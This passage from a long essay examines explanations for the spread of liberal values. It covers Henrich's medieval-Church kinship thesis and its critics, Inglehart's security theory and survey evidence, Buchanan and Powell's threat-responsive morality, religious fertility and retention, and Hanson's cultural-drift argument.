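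The rules could have mattered even if people did not fully obey them. A ban on first-cousin marriage is much easier to police than a wider one, and a family that had to seek permission or move its daughters further away would have lost some of its cohesion. But nobody knows how many peasants complied in 900, and every later step in the argument depends on their compliance.

The three historians also describe cousin marriage as rampant in Europe between 1750 and 1850, when families used it to keep capital together. Charles Darwin married his first cousin in 1839. In the same period Britain industrialised and abolished slavery. Perhaps cousin marriage no longer had much effect once clans and lineage property had gone, or perhaps the psychology outlasted the rules that produced it. According to Harvard Magazine's *Can the Catholic Church Help Explain Western Psychology?*, the marriage taboos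 had begun to loosen in the thirteenth century, yet the team expected lasting effects. Under either explanation, twentieth-century cousin marriage is a poor guide to medieval kinship, although the study uses it as one.

Modern missions provide better evidence that churches can change families. Henrich cites Bergeron's study of people in one Congolese city, which compared members of the same ethnic groups whose home villages were nearer to or farther from abandoned Christian missions. Those from villages nearer a mission had weaker kinship ties and a different moral psychology. The study suggests that the mechanism is possible, but it is weaker evidence about the ninth century, when the Church had fewer means of reaching ordinary people.

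### Counting related societies

Norway and Sweden share ancestors, related languages and a border, so weak kinship in both countries is not two independent pieces of evidence. Passmore and Watts reanalysed the comparison between countries using a family tree of languages to account for shared history. In the original comparison, a century under the Western Church was associated with a score 0.23 standard deviations lower on the Kinship Intensity Index. In the new analysis, the difference was 0.06, with a plausible range of 0.01 to 0.10.

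Henrich replies that this method removes part of the effect it should measure. The Church reached Kent, the people of that region eventually conquered Wales, Scotland and Ireland, and they spread their language and religion together. Attributing whatever English-speaking places have in common to their shared language leaves little for the Church to explain, even if the Church caused those similarities. He is right that 0.06 may be too low, but by the same reasoning 0.23 may be too high, because English conquerors also brought their property law and government, and comparing countries does not show which of these mattered. The 2019 study adjusted for the closeness of countries, but its adjustment changes only how certain an estimate is, not its size.

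Passmore and Watts also object to the exposure measure, which counts a country as exposed only from the time its rulers adopted the Church's marriage policies. Rulers of peoples with weak kinship may have adopted these policies sooner, so weak kinship could be partly a cause of longer exposure rather than a result of it. The objection is weaker against the European comparison, which measures exposure by bishops rather than laws, though bishops may also have settled first where they were welcome.

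### Success without approval

Neither Henrich nor his critics claim that medieval churchmen wanted to create individualists. Schulz and colleagues describe a Church that had become obsessed with incest. The anthropologist Jack Goody proposed that the Church wanted families to have fewer heirs so that they would leave it more property. On either account, a bishop who forbade a marriage in 800 was not trying to promote trade, universities or elected parliaments, which were centuries away.

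If Henrich is right, the psychology then spread by nearly every means that cultural group selection allows. Ireland permitted polygyny until the Norman conquest, after which the Church's programme arrived. European settlers later carried their family habits to the Americas and Australia. The three historians say colonialism, not early bishops, explains why maps of kinship look the same in France, Canada and Mexico. Schulz and colleagues could agree, since they adjusted for migration after 1500 to account for the movement of people who had lived under the Church. However, *Colonial Rule and Religious Change* (2026), which uses colonial borders in West Africa, found that the effect of colonial rule on religion depended on how stratified a society already was. The tightness of its kinship made no difference, perhaps because nearly every society in the sample had tight kinship.

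None of these steps required anyone to judge that individualism or fairness to strangers was right. The marriage bans would have produced these traits, and European expansion would have spread them, even if the traits were moral mistakes. So Henrich's history, if true, is not evidence that people adopted the values because they saw their merit. It is also unclear how much the values themselves drove the expansion, since guns and disease could have helped Europeans spread almost any family system across the Atlantic.

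Huemer thinks that bias toward one's own group distorts moral judgment, so he could reply that a policy that weakened clans may have removed an obstacle to seeing the truth, whatever the bishops intended. Similarly, a man who takes up astronomy because a broken leg keeps him in bed can still make real discoveries. But this reply needs a separate reason to believe that people without clans judge better, not just differently. In kin-based societies, someone who refuses to favour his brother may seem heartless, and Henrich notes that some societies see nepotism as a mark of good character.

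Liberal values are also not the same as WEIRD psychology. The 24 measures cover trust, conformity and fairness, but not the belief that all people are moral equals. In the symposium, the anthropologist Agustín Fuentes complains that Henrich's book barely mentions slavery or colonialism, and asks whether WEIRD psychology might even have helped cause them. Henrich replies that the Aztecs, Romans and Persians also conquered and enslaved, so those crimes need explaining and cannot be the first cause of Western power. That is a fair point about causes, but it means that WEIRD psychology did not keep the West from behaving as other empires had.

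Some of the American founders owned slaves while declaring all men equal, and Henrich argues that this contradiction was harder for analytical thinkers to live with because they knew they would have to resolve it. He says they could do so either by freeing the slaves or by deciding that slaves were a different kind of being. According to Schulz and colleagues, much of Europe had weak kinship by 1500, yet Europeans ran the Atlantic slave trade for the next three centuries.

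## The case that security and wealth change values

If the Church's marriage rules helped make Europe liberal, something later must have helped too, and prosperity is one candidate. Some social scientists think liberal values spread because people who live safely and comfortably want different things from people who don't. On this view, values would change even in a country with no rivals to compete with or copy. Huemer's coincidence argument does not count against this explanation, because prosperity is a single cause with wide effects.

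### Growing up safe

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that economic development leads people to care less about obedience to the group and more about self-expression and personal autonomy, because it gives them existential security, the sense that they can take their survival for granted. Democracy Digest's *World Values Survey confirms democracy’s long-term, but fragile appeal* reports the survey organisation's version of the claim, which is that everyone wants free choice, but people who grow up unsure of surviving put physical and economic security first. A farmer whose harvest may fail needs children who obey him and neighbours who will feed him, and he can lose both if his daughter insists on choosing her own husband.

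Inglehart also thought that people form their basic values when they are young and mostly keep them. A society's values would then change mainly as younger generations replace older ones. Suppose 30% of people who grew up in hardship support free choice, compared with 60% of those who grew up in security, and that adults are aged 18 to 77, with equal numbers at every age. Twenty years after the first secure generation reaches adulthood, a third of adults belong to it or to later ones, and overall support has risen only from 30% to 40%. Support reaches 60% after sixty years. So a country can be rich for decades before its values resemble those of countries that have been rich for longer.

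Christian Welzel, who worked with Inglehart, measures the change with an index of emancipative values, built from twelve questions in the World Values Survey. Three are about whether children should be raised to be independent and imaginative or obedient. Three are about whether men have a better claim than women to jobs, university places and political leadership. Three are about whether divorce, abortion and homosexuality can be justified, and three are about how much priority people give to free speech and having a say in public decisions. The index overlaps only partly with Huemer's liberal values, since it covers sexual freedom in detail and omits slavery, torture and war.

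According to *Cultures and Persons*, Welzel found that emancipative values rose over time in almost all the nations sampled, fastest in knowledge economies and slowest in traditional ones. Over four decades of the survey, people in countries with similar incomes also tended to give similar answers.

Generational replacement cannot explain all of this change. On a scale from 0 to 1, Canadians' average rating of how justifiable homosexuality is rose from 0.49 to 0.74 between about 2000 and 2020. Using the ages in the example above, about a third of adults would have been replaced in that time. For replacement alone to raise the average by 0.25, the new adults would have had to score 0.75 higher on average than the people who died, which is most of the scale. Many Canadians must have changed their minds as adults, and they may have been responding to conditions, arguments, or one another.

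### A switch that responds to danger

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, the philosophers Buchanan and Powell offer an evolutionary explanation of why safety might have this effect. They compare people to water fleas, some species of which grow spines and a helmet only if they detect chemical traces of predators in the water where they develop. This armour slows a flea down and uses energy, so across many ponds, fleas that grow it only when predators are present do better than those that always or never have it.

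Buchanan and Powell think people have a similar flexible response to strangers. People who grow up among signs that outsiders are dangerous develop an exclusive morality, which reserves sympathy and fair treatment mainly for their own group. These signs include hostility, competition for scarce resources, infectious disease, and foreign customs that seem to threaten cooperation at home. Where the signs are weak, people can develop a more inclusive morality, but they may not. Like armour, exclusion has a drawback, because a band that treats every stranger as an enemy loses trade, allies and marriage partners.

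Buchanan and Powell call inclusive morality a "luxury good", meaning that it is likely to be widespread and stable only where people have escaped the harsh conditions in which humans evolved. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds the term strange but thinks the point is probably right.

Some of the evidence comes from history. Opposition to slavery and concern for animals became common around the mid-eighteenth century, when productivity took off in Britain and western Europe. Severe recessions tend to bring more racist and xenophobic behaviour. In failed states and war zones, people grow closer to their own group and more hostile to others. Outbreaks of diseases such as Ebola have led people far from any danger to favour harsh policies toward foreigners.

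Prosperity and abolition don't match closely, however. Britain grew richer for most of the eighteenth century while it was one of the largest slave traders in the world. Besides prosperity, Buchanan and Powell point to high literacy, cheap print, freedom of expression and a government that responded to public opinion, and they say the abolitionists used all of these skilfully. The campaigners arranged speaking tours by freed Africans, to answer the claim that Africans were not rational, and gave clergymen ready-made sermons against slavery.

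The recessions and epidemics fit the model less well than they seem to. A water flea grows its armour while it is developing, so the comparison suggests that danger in childhood shapes a person's morality for life. But the people who turn against foreigners within weeks of an outbreak are mostly adults, so some faster process must be changing them. Buchanan and Powell say nobody knows the precise pathway and that their theory requires only that one exists.

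They also cite Corey Fincher and Randy Thornhill's finding that, across cultures, people tend to be more xenophobic and authoritarian where infectious disease is more common. But countries with a lot of disease are usually poor and often badly governed, so the correlation doesn't show that disease is responsible.

More direct evidence comes from the ultimatum game, which Henrich and his colleagues ran in many societies. One player proposes how to split a sum of money with a stranger, and the other states in advance which offers she will refuse. If she refuses the actual offer, neither player gets anything. People from societies with developed markets were much more likely to offer strangers a fair share. This shows that treatment of strangers varies with social conditions, but the condition here is trade, not safety. Buchanan and Powell say that fair norms spread in market societies through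 cultural selection, so even their account doesn't rely on living conditions alone.

The Saint-Domingue revolt is also a counterexample to the claim that security comes first. The enslaved people who revolted had almost no security, yet they risked their lives for freedom. This is a bigger problem for the survey organisation's claim than for Buchanan and Powell's, which is about why people extend concern to others. Perhaps people demand rights for themselves whenever they have a chance of getting them, as Cofnas thinks, and security mainly affects whether they grant rights to others.

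### Foragers, farmers and fossil fuels

The historian Ian Morris traces values to the way a society captures energy. In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), he argues that foragers tended to value equality and tolerate considerable violence. Farmers accepted steep hierarchies of wealth, rank and sex, but tolerated less violence. People who live on coal, oil and gas tend to value equality again, at least in politics and between the sexes, and they tolerate very little violence. In his account, the energy a society captures limits how many people can live together, which affects what kind of organisation works, and people come to favour the values that suit that organisation.

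Morris's explanation covers far more of history than surveys can, and it explains why the liberal trend would speed up with industry. It is also hard to test, because the stages are so broad that each includes many exceptions. The doubts about whether foragers were equal apply to Morris as much as to Cofnas. Slavery is also a difficulty for his explanation, since early steam-powered cotton mills ran largely on cotton that slaves had grown, and for decades the mills and slavery expanded together. Competition is part of Morris's explanation too, because he thinks societies whose values suited their source of energy tended to do better than others.

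### Rich aristocrats and a switch with no history

Huemer considers a simple form of the security view in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*. He imagines a gene that inclines people toward illiberal beliefs when resources are scarce and toward liberal beliefs when they are well off. He sees no reason why natural selection would have favoured it. He also points out that the rich and secure people of the past were aristocrats, who oppressed everyone else. A gene that responded to the wealth of the whole society would avoid that problem, but humans lived in poor societies for almost their entire history, so natural selection had no opportunity to shape a response to living in a rich one.

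Buchanan and Powell have a good explanation of how their switch could have evolved. It responds to danger from outsiders, which varied long before anyone was rich. Early humans sometimes traded over long distances, married outside their group and made military alliances, and groups that were always hostile would have lost these benefits. Natural selection could therefore have favoured people who were wary in some circumstances and friendly in others. An industrial society would then change values without further genetic change, by keeping an unusually large number of people in safe conditions that had once been rare and local.

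Buchanan and Powell allow that flexibility may not be an adaptation. Early humans might have lived in tiny families and cooperated with anyone they met, since anyone they met was probably a relative. As groups grew and came into contact, cultures that taught people to distinguish "us" from "them" would have done better. In that case, culture restricts a response that was originally open, and safer conditions could loosen the restriction. Buchanan and Powell think this is less likely, because chimpanzees and bonobos both live in groups and the ancestor we share with them probably did too.

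The comparison between chimpanzees and bonobos is weaker evidence than it might seem that animals become peaceful when conditions improve. Chimpanzees compete for scattered food and often raid and kill their neighbours, while bonobos have plenty of food and are relatively peaceful. But bonobos also have smaller teeth and shorter faces, like domesticated animals, which suggests that natural selection changed them genetically. So abundance can favour peace over many generations, but this doesn't show that an individual animal becomes more peaceful within its lifetime.

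A larger gap in the theory is the step from tolerating strangers to regarding them as equals. Buchanan and Powell concede that attitudes toward outsiders in prehistory were probably strategic and self-interested. A trader may deal fairly with a foreign partner because he wants to trade again next year, and still think his own people are better. To explain the belief in moral equality, they rely on what they call open-ended normativity, people's capacity to examine and revise inherited norms. They also link an exclusive outlook to dogmatism and to reluctance to notice contradictions in one's own beliefs. Huemer could accept all of this and treat danger as one more source of bias.

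Aristocrats are harder to reconcile with this theory. Medieval dukes ate well but could lose their lands or lives to rivals, so insecurity might explain their values. That explanation does not fit the sugar planters who retired to England in the eighteenth century. They lived about as safely as anyone then could, and they lobbied to keep the slave trade.

Buchanan and Powell's better reply is that security makes inclusive morality possible but does not produce it by itself. People also need some incentive to cooperate with strangers, which markets often provide. A planter had no such incentive to treat slaves as equals, because he could take their labour by force. This reply protects the theory, but if wealth makes people liberal only when combined with the right markets, enough literacy and free speech, then wealth alone predicts much less, and it is harder to say what evidence would count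 against the theory.

### Which came first

If security changes values, income or safety should rise first and values should follow. In *Religious change preceded economic change in the 20th century*, Ruck, Bentley and Lawson (2018) tested this order with answers given since 1990 to the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. To reach back to 1900, they assumed that people's values reflect the time when they were young. So they used the answers of a woman born in the 1920s and interviewed in 1995 as evidence of her country's values several decades earlier. They checked whether each country's values predicted its later income per head, or its income per head predicted its later values.

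Ruck and colleagues found that countries became less religious before they became richer. An increase of one standard deviation in secularization was associated with income per head about $1,000 higher after ten years and $5,000 higher after thirty, in 1990 dollars. Income barely predicted later secularization. Tolerance of things like divorce, abortion and homosexuality predicted growth even better, and once they took tolerance into account, secularization added almost nothing to the prediction. They suggest that tolerance may help growth by allowing more people, especially women, to take part in the economy. They also say that a third factor may have driven both religion and income, if religion responded to it faster than income did.

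Ruck, Bentley and Lawson (2020), in *Cultural prerequisites of socioeconomic development*, extended the test to schooling, democracy and life expectancy. They reduced survey answers from 109 countries to two measures, secular-rationality and cosmopolitanism. Secular-rationality combines weak religion with political activity and respect for individual rights. Cosmopolitanism combines respect for individual rights with trust in outsiders and in people who break social norms. Secular-rationality predicted later income and secondary schooling, and cosmopolitanism predicted later democracy. Neither income nor democracy predicted anything that came later.

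The life expectancy result is worse for Inglehart's theory than the income result. Life expectancy is probably the better measure of existential security, because it reflects whether children survive and adults can expect to grow old. It predicted later democracy and schooling but neither measure of values.

These results depend on a method that could date changes in values too early. Suppose a country grows rich between 1950 and 1990, and this makes everyone more tolerant, including the old. A woman born in 1920 then gives tolerant answers in 1995, and the method assigns her tolerance to a time before the growth that caused it. Simulations by Ruck and colleagues suggested that slow shifts of this kind cause little error. They also found that the differences between generations mostly lasted from one survey to the next. But these differences also last when young and old change together, and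 the Canadian answers show how far a whole population can move in twenty years. The studies are therefore good evidence that values are not simply a by-product of income, but weaker evidence that values changed first.

*Cultures and Persons* reports that Welzel found, across 49 nations, that growth in wealth and a rise in emancipative values each predicted the other. But he compared changes in the two over the same period, so his results cannot show which changed first. He also had to fill in missing early surveys by extending later trends backward.

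Economists have asked the same question about democracy. Rich countries are much more likely to be democratic, but Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson, James Robinson and Pierre Yared found in *Income and Democracy* (2008) that the link disappears when each country is compared with its own past. Countries that grew faster than others did not become more democratic than others. They concluded that historical events probably set some countries on a path toward both wealth and democracy. Their result agrees with Ruck and colleagues' finding that income does not predict later democracy, though a government can stay autocratic while its citizens' values change. (Whether democracy makes countries richer is a separate question for a later section.)

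Values also seem to spread between countries with related cultures. When Ruck and colleagues added their two measures together, Western Europe and the countries Europeans had settled scored highest. The share of a country's people descended from Germanic-speaking nations predicted the score more strongly than the share descended from Italic- or Slavic-speaking ones. Copying between similar cultures would produce this pattern, but so would the medieval history Henrich describes. Japan is an exception that fits Inglehart's account, because it became rich without European ancestry and its score is also among the highest.

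### Rich countries growing apart

The world's values have become less alike, although one might expect them to converge if security made people liberal everywhere and most countries were growing richer. The World Values Survey asked the same 40 questions about values in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022, and national averages moved further apart on 27 of them. The gaps widened most on homosexuality, where the spread of national averages more than doubled, and on euthanasia, divorce and whether children should learn obedience. Over the same period, countries in the same region grew more similar to one another. The divergence appears to have slowed since the 2000s.

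Most of the divergence came from rich Western countries moving away from everyone else. A security theorist can explain part of this, because they would expect rich countries to change first. Welzel found that emancipative values rose nearly everywhere, which is compatible with countries growing further apart if those values rose fastest where they were already highest. But some countries moved in the opposite direction. The share of people who thought obedience an important quality in children fell from 39% to 18% in Australia but rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan, even though Pakistan had also become richer.

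Hong Kong and Canada make a fairer comparison, because each had an income of about $25,000 a head in 2000 and about $50,000 in 2020. While Canada's rating of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74, Hong Kong's rose from 0.29 to 0.44. Both rose by about half, so Hong Kong moved in the direction that Inglehart would predict, but the gap between them widened from 0.20 to 0.30. Inglehart could say that many older people in Hong Kong grew up when the city was much poorer, so its values should still catch up with Canada's, but we won't be able to test that prediction for another few decades.

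The pattern across regions is harder for him to explain. Within Europe, richer countries have values further from the world's average. In Asia and Africa there is no clear relationship, though those comparisons involve fewer countries. Several Arab states have become very rich without becoming much less religious. Wealth may therefore strengthen whatever a society already prizes, or it may make values more liberal only in societies with a certain history. Either possibility would also be a problem for Huemer, who describes societies around the world as converging on liberal values. However, forty years is short compared with the trend he has in mind.

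### When security falls

If security explains liberal values, people should lose some of those values when security falls. War, recession or epidemics could reduce security, as could a world in which human labour has little economic value, which a later section considers. Inglehart's version of the theory predicts that a short crisis will have little lasting effect, because most adults formed their values before it, but that a long one will leave a generation less liberal for life.

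Buchanan and Powell expect people to respond to perceived danger even when it isn't real. They argue that evolution left people quick to see strangers as threats, because wrongly trusting a dangerous stranger could be fatal, while wrongly avoiding a harmless one meant only losing a chance to trade. People also generalise more readily from one outsider's violence than from another's kindness. Leaders who gain from hostility can exploit both tendencies, and the hostility can then become justified, because a group treated as an enemy may start to behave like one.

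Buchanan and Powell cite a Nazi manual that told teachers to instil the Golden Rule in their pupils and to explain that it applied only to "racial comrades". Nazi propaganda that compared Jews to rats and bacteria exploited the fear of disease. Buchanan and Powell also mention white Southerners in the 1950s and 1960s who blamed "outside agitators" for the campaign against segregation.

This part of their theory fits a good deal of history, but it can be hard to disprove. If false beliefs about danger have the same effect as real danger, any illiberal turn in a safe and wealthy country can be blamed on a false sense of threat. To test the idea, researchers would need to measure how threatened people felt before their values changed, and check whether the places where fear rose were the ones that became less liberal.

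Only early results are available from the newest surveys. The World Values Survey began its eighth wave in January 2024 and planned to continue it until 2026, with a joint European round in the final year under the European Values Study's *Cooperation agreement* (2023). According to diaNEOsis' *World Values Survey* (2026), 1,200 Greeks answered the questions in spring 2025, eight years after the previous Greek survey. About nine in ten still thought democracy was a good way to govern, 7 points fewer than in 2017. Approval of a strong leader whom neither parliament nor elections could check rose by 8.7 points to 17.7%, and approval of military government rose by the same amount to 14.5%.

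On a simple reading of the security view, these numbers should have moved in the opposite direction. Greece was recovering from its debt crisis, and people's average sense of control over their own lives rose from 6 to 6.8 out of 10. Trust in parliament rose by 15 points and trust in the European Union by 25, so Greeks had not turned against institutions or outsiders in general. However, a sense of control is not quite the same as security, and Greeks had also lived through a pandemic and a sharp rise in the cost of living in the meantime.

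Inglehart's theory fits the evidence on young people better. Only about 83% of Greeks aged 18 to 35 approved of democracy, and all of them were 20 or younger in 2010, when the debt crisis was beginning. Hardship in youth may have had a lasting effect on their values, but it may also be that young people are always less attached to democracy and become more attached as they age. A single survey cannot distinguish these explanations, so researchers will have to ask the same generation again when it is middle-aged.

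## Births, retention and weaker selection between cultures

Inglehart's theory covers how upbringing shapes what people want, but not how many people grow up in each kind of family. Differential reproduction means that people with different values have different numbers of surviving children, like the tolerant and intolerant couples in the first section. In most places researchers have looked, religious people have more children than secular people, so from births alone we would expect societies to become more religious and, in many respects, less liberal.

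### A growing minority and a shrinking majority

Suppose that 1% of a country belongs to a strict religious minority whose couples raise five children each, and that 80% of those children stay in the faith as adults (the group's retention). Each couple then leaves four members behind, so the minority doubles every generation. Couples in the majority raise 1.6 children each, so the majority shrinks by a fifth every generation. The majority starts out 99 times larger, and this ratio falls by a factor of 2 / 0.8, or 2.5, each generation. Since 2.5⁵ is about 98, the two groups reach equal size after about five generations, or 125 to 150 years. If retention is only 48%, each couple leaves 2.4 members behind, the ratio falls by a factor of 1.5, and the groups reach equal size after about eleven generations.

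This calculation subtracts the people who leave from the minority but doesn't add them to the majority, which most of them would probably join. If they do, and then have 1.6 children per couple like the rest of the majority, the groups still reach equal size between the fifth and sixth generation at 80% retention. The minority's share of the population then levels off at about 71%. At 48% retention, the groups never reach equal size. The minority loses slightly more than half its children to the majority in every generation, and its share never rises above about 24%.

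*Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* (Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues, 2022) gives the condition for such a group to grow. If it attracts no converts, the number of daughters per woman multiplied by retention must be more than 1. The minority above has 2.5 daughters per woman, so it needs to keep more than 40% of its children. The paper is about population size, but a value can gain share even while the group that holds it shrinks. For example, a minority that shrinks by 10% a generation gains share if the majority shrinks by 20%.

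### Births against switching

Americans who regularly attend church have about half a child more than those who never attend, according to the political scientist Eric Kaufmann in MercatorNet's *It still looks like the religious will inherit the earth*. American conservatives also tend to have more children than liberals, partly because more of them are religious.

Arenberg and colleagues found that completed fertility was about 20% lower among American women born in the 1970s than among those born in the 1940s, for religious and secular women alike. Religious women therefore kept the same relative advantage in births, which should have continued to raise the religious share of the population. Instead, the proportion of Americans who reported being religious fell from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019.

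A rough calculation shows how much switching this took. Suppose religious couples had 2.1 children and nonreligious couples 1.6, to match Kaufmann's half-child gap. If every child had kept the parents' outlook, the religious share would have risen from 57% to about 63.5% in a generation. For it to fall to 43% instead, about a third of the religious couples' children must have left, after subtracting converts in the other direction. This estimate ignores immigration and treats the 31 years as one generation. In the Price equation, the effect of births was positive, but the change between parents and children was negative and about three times as large.

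In *Secularism, fundamentalism or Catholicism*, Skirbekk, Kaufmann and Goujon (2010) projected the religious make-up of the United States by dividing Americans into 11 ethnic and religious groups, each with its own pattern of births, migration and religious switching. If trends in births and migration continued, Hispanic Catholics would grow from 10% of the population in 2003 to 18% in 2043, and the nonreligious share would peak before 2043. According to McClendon's (2013) review of *Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth?*, also published in 2010, Kaufmann argued that births and migration were about to replace switching as the main causes of religious change in the West.

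The trends did not continue. Hispanic fertility in the United States has since fallen below the replacement level of about 2.1 children per woman. Pew Research Center (2022) modelled several US scenarios up to 2070 and found that religious switching in adulthood had a far greater effect than birth rates or parents' success in passing on their religion. Pew demographer Conrad Hackett told The Salt Lake Tribune (2022) that he expected switching to remain the largest source of change.

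Kaufmann agrees that secularism currently gains more from people leaving religion than it loses to religious people's higher birth rates. He expects departures to slow because, once unbelief is respectable, the half-hearted leave and mostly convinced believers remain. He thinks this has already happened in Scandinavia and France, where the nonreligious seem to have levelled off at about half the population. In MercatorNet's *Shall the religious inherit the earth?*, an interview about the book, he predicted that secularism would start to decline around mid-century, but his later article predicts only a plateau.

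Pew's surveys show the Christian share of American adults holding roughly steady since about 2019, so a plateau may have come early. Births cannot have stopped the decline so abruptly, because even if religious women have half a child more on average than nonreligious women, that raises the religious share by only about two points a decade. Fewer people must have been leaving Christianity, or more joining.

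Migration can change how religious a population is faster than births can. In the 2000s the number of religious people in England and Wales fell by more than 2 million, but in London it rose by 440,000 as 1.6 million people who were not white British settled there. In seven London boroughs the nonreligious share of the population fell.

### Groups that keep their children

Kaufmann's case is strongest for strict groups such as the Amish and the Haredim (ultra-Orthodox Jews). They have many children, and few members leave because leaving usually means losing friends, family and identity. Haredi fertility in Israel was about 6.5 children per woman through the 2010s, according to official statistics, even as more Haredi women took jobs and more Haredim used the internet. The Haredim mostly support parties of the religious right, so their high birth rate is also changing Israeli politics.

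Growth of this kind is hard to sustain. The sociologist Rodney Stark projected 63 million Mormons by 2080 if their numbers grew by 30% a decade. By the Mormon Church's own count, membership grew by 18% between 2010 and 2020, from 14.1 million to 16.7 million. Fertility in Utah also fell below replacement. Amish growth depends partly on cheap farmland, and the Amish communities with the fewest farmers have the lowest fertility and retention, though this correlation doesn't show that giving up farming lowers either one.

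Strict groups also owe much of their retention to how hard it is to leave. High retention is therefore weak evidence that members' children would find the group's beliefs persuasive if they could leave without losing their families.

### Large families and genes

Children may inherit a tendency to have large families whether or not they share their parents' values. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) adds this tendency to the United Nations' method of forecasting population. Studies of twins and families in rich countries attribute roughly 20% to 40% of the variation in family size to genes, and Collins and Page used 30%.

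Selection acts on fertility because large families produce more of the next generation. Suppose half of all women have one child and half have three. The average woman has two children, but three of every four children grow up in three-child families, so the average child comes from a family with 2.5 children. If heritability is 30%, the next generation's fertility moves 30% of the way from 2 to 2.5, to 2.15.

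Collins and Page assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, so the average child always comes from a family with one more child than the average woman has. Their model therefore raises fertility by about 0.3 children per woman each generation once a country has completed its transition to low birth rates, whatever the starting level. By the end of the century, it projects 2.21 children per woman worldwide and a population of 12.4 billion, compared with 1.82 and 11.3 billion under the UN method.

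Arenberg and colleagues point out that a model in which fertility can only rise doesn't fit the last half-century in rich countries. They also found that in 46 of 48 mostly poorer countries, women born in the late 1980s had fewer children by age 30, on average, than women born in the early 1950s. In India this was true of all 16 groups they defined by region, religion, schooling and urban or rural residence. Collins and Page accept that cultural change could speed up or delay the rise they predict, and so far culture has been much the stronger force.

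Even if genes for wanting children eventually raise birth rates, liberal values need not decline. A secular couple who badly want children pass on that desire as much as a religious couple do. Selection would favour illiberal values only if families with these genes also tended to hold those values, and their children inherited the genes and kept the values.

### Hanson's cultural drift

In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson argues that humans succeeded because natural selection acted on their cultures, and that this process has broken down. He thinks norms now change without selection to correct them, which he calls cultural drift, and he sees falling birth rates as a symptom.

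Hanson tells an interviewer in Ivan's *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift* that selection keeps cultures well adapted if there are many of them, if bad norms have serious consequences, and if neither the environment nor the norms change too fast. He thinks the world met these conditions in 1700, when hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, each of about a thousand people, lived close to famine, war and disease. A village that adopted a harmful marriage custom would shrink, and its neighbours would absorb it. The world's population doubled only about every thousand years, so customs had time to adapt.

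Since then, he argues, governments have merged the peasant cultures into one or two hundred nations, whose elites have come to share a single outlook. Because of peace and wealth, cultures hardly ever die. The world economy doubles in less than twenty years, and people admire activists who campaign to change norms for reasons unrelated to survival. The main selection pressure left is differences in birth rates, which take centuries to have an effect.

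Hanson worries about weaker selection only for rules that a whole society must share. Firms still compete, and technology improves quickly, because one company can try a new method without asking the others. His example of a shared rule is organ donation, which he says only Iran allows, though he seems to mean paid donation. If the practice is good, it can spread only if Iran does so well that other countries notice and copy it.

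He supports the claim that selection between whole cultures matters with two comparisons. Industries with many small firms innovate more than those with a few large ones, and more of today's species come from fragmented habitats, such as rivers and coral reefs. These comparisons are suggestive, but firms and species have clearer boundaries than cultures. His interviewer objects that the finance departments of two companies may have more in common than finance and engineering within one company.

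Hanson expects the world's population and economy to peak and then decline, and innovation to stop. The Amish and the Haredim, who have been doubling every twenty years, would then dominate the world in a few centuries. There are about 2.5 million of them, so they would reach 10 billion after about twelve doublings, or 240 years. The projection assumes that they would keep the same birth and retention rates even after they filled the world's cities and had no surrounding society to avoid. Hanson thinks they would then create a new rich, peaceful world culture that would also drift.

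### Why did birth rates fall?

Birth rates may have fallen because habits that once led to children no longer do. People evolved to want sex and status, and contraception and long careers let them have both without children. Hanson lists nine explanations of this sort in *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?*, including pensions that replace children as support in old age. He argues that these explain why fertility fell, while weak selection explains why nothing has corrected it. He estimates that strong selection would correct such problems about 5.5 times faster, but this figure is the median of five chatbots' guesses and is weak evidence.

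French history poses a problem for Hanson's account. Birth rates in France began to fall in the late eighteenth century, about a hundred years before the date he gives for the government merging many peasant cultures into one nation. If selection between those cultures was as strong as he says, villages with small families should have lost ground to villages with large ones. Weak selection doesn't explain how low fertility began, though it may help explain why it has lasted.

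Colleran's *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (2016) separates the origin, spread and persistence of low fertility, because each may have different causes. People tend to copy prestigious people, many of whom had few children because they were pursuing their positions. Relatives encourage one another to have children, and modern people have fewer relatives around them. The economists Nakakuni, Tertilt and Yum report in a review that a person's childbearing also affects that of co-workers and others in their social network, according to an abstract in RePEc's *New Economics Papers on Evolutionary Economics* (2026). These social influences let a small-family norm spread among people whose own parents had many children.

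Small families could still be a good long-term strategy if their better-educated children went on to have more descendants, but Colleran reports that no evidence supports this. She also describes theories in which low fertility leaves people with fewer descendants but helps their group compete for wealth and immigrants. If those theories are right, selection between groups is part of why births have fallen, so the fall does not show that such selection has stopped. A rich country with few births can fill its workforce from abroad, and its values survive if the newcomers adopt them.

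### What is wrong with losing?

Hanson calls low fertility maladaptive, meaning that cultures with it tend to disappear, but that doesn't make it bad. The forum post *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks from whose point of view drift is a problem. If the Amish replace modern liberal societies, selection is working normally. The harms Hanson mentions, such as centuries of stagnation and a less liberal world, are harms by the standards of the culture that would die out.

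Hanson answers that people who want their descendants to achieve anything need to have descendants. This gives someone with long-term goals a good reason to care about survival, but it does not show that the values that survive are better. A liberal could agree with him and conclude that liberals should have more children or make it easier to raise them in liberal societies.

Hanson faces a similar difficulty, because he wants to restore selection between cultures but also to save some modern values, such as the search for truth, that the selected cultures might discard. His interviewer notices this problem in *Considerations on Cultural Drift* but does not fully resolve it. One solution is to judge values on their merits and treat adaptiveness only as a limit on which of them can last. Hanson would then need to give moral reasons for valuing the search for truth.

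The interviewer also doubts that innovation will stop. The population models behind that forecast describe a possibility, as Charles Jones, one of their creators, says. Boyd and Richerson think universities and other specialised institutions have made progress depend less on the number of people. Hanson thinks Boyd doesn't know the relevant economics. If Boyd and Richerson are right, a smaller liberal society could stay rich for a long time while strict groups grew around it.

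### Does the missing birth advantage help Huemer?

Huemer saw no birth advantage for liberals, and his trilemma relied partly on this. Modern evidence suggests that secular and liberal people have fewer children than others. Differences in birth rates therefore did not produce the liberal trend in countries like the United States, and may have slowed it.

This rules out births as the explanation, but few of his strongest rivals rely on births. Cofnas, Hopster and Inglehart do not, and Henrich's account uses them mainly for earlier centuries. A value can also spread among groups through imitation and conquest while its holders have small families.

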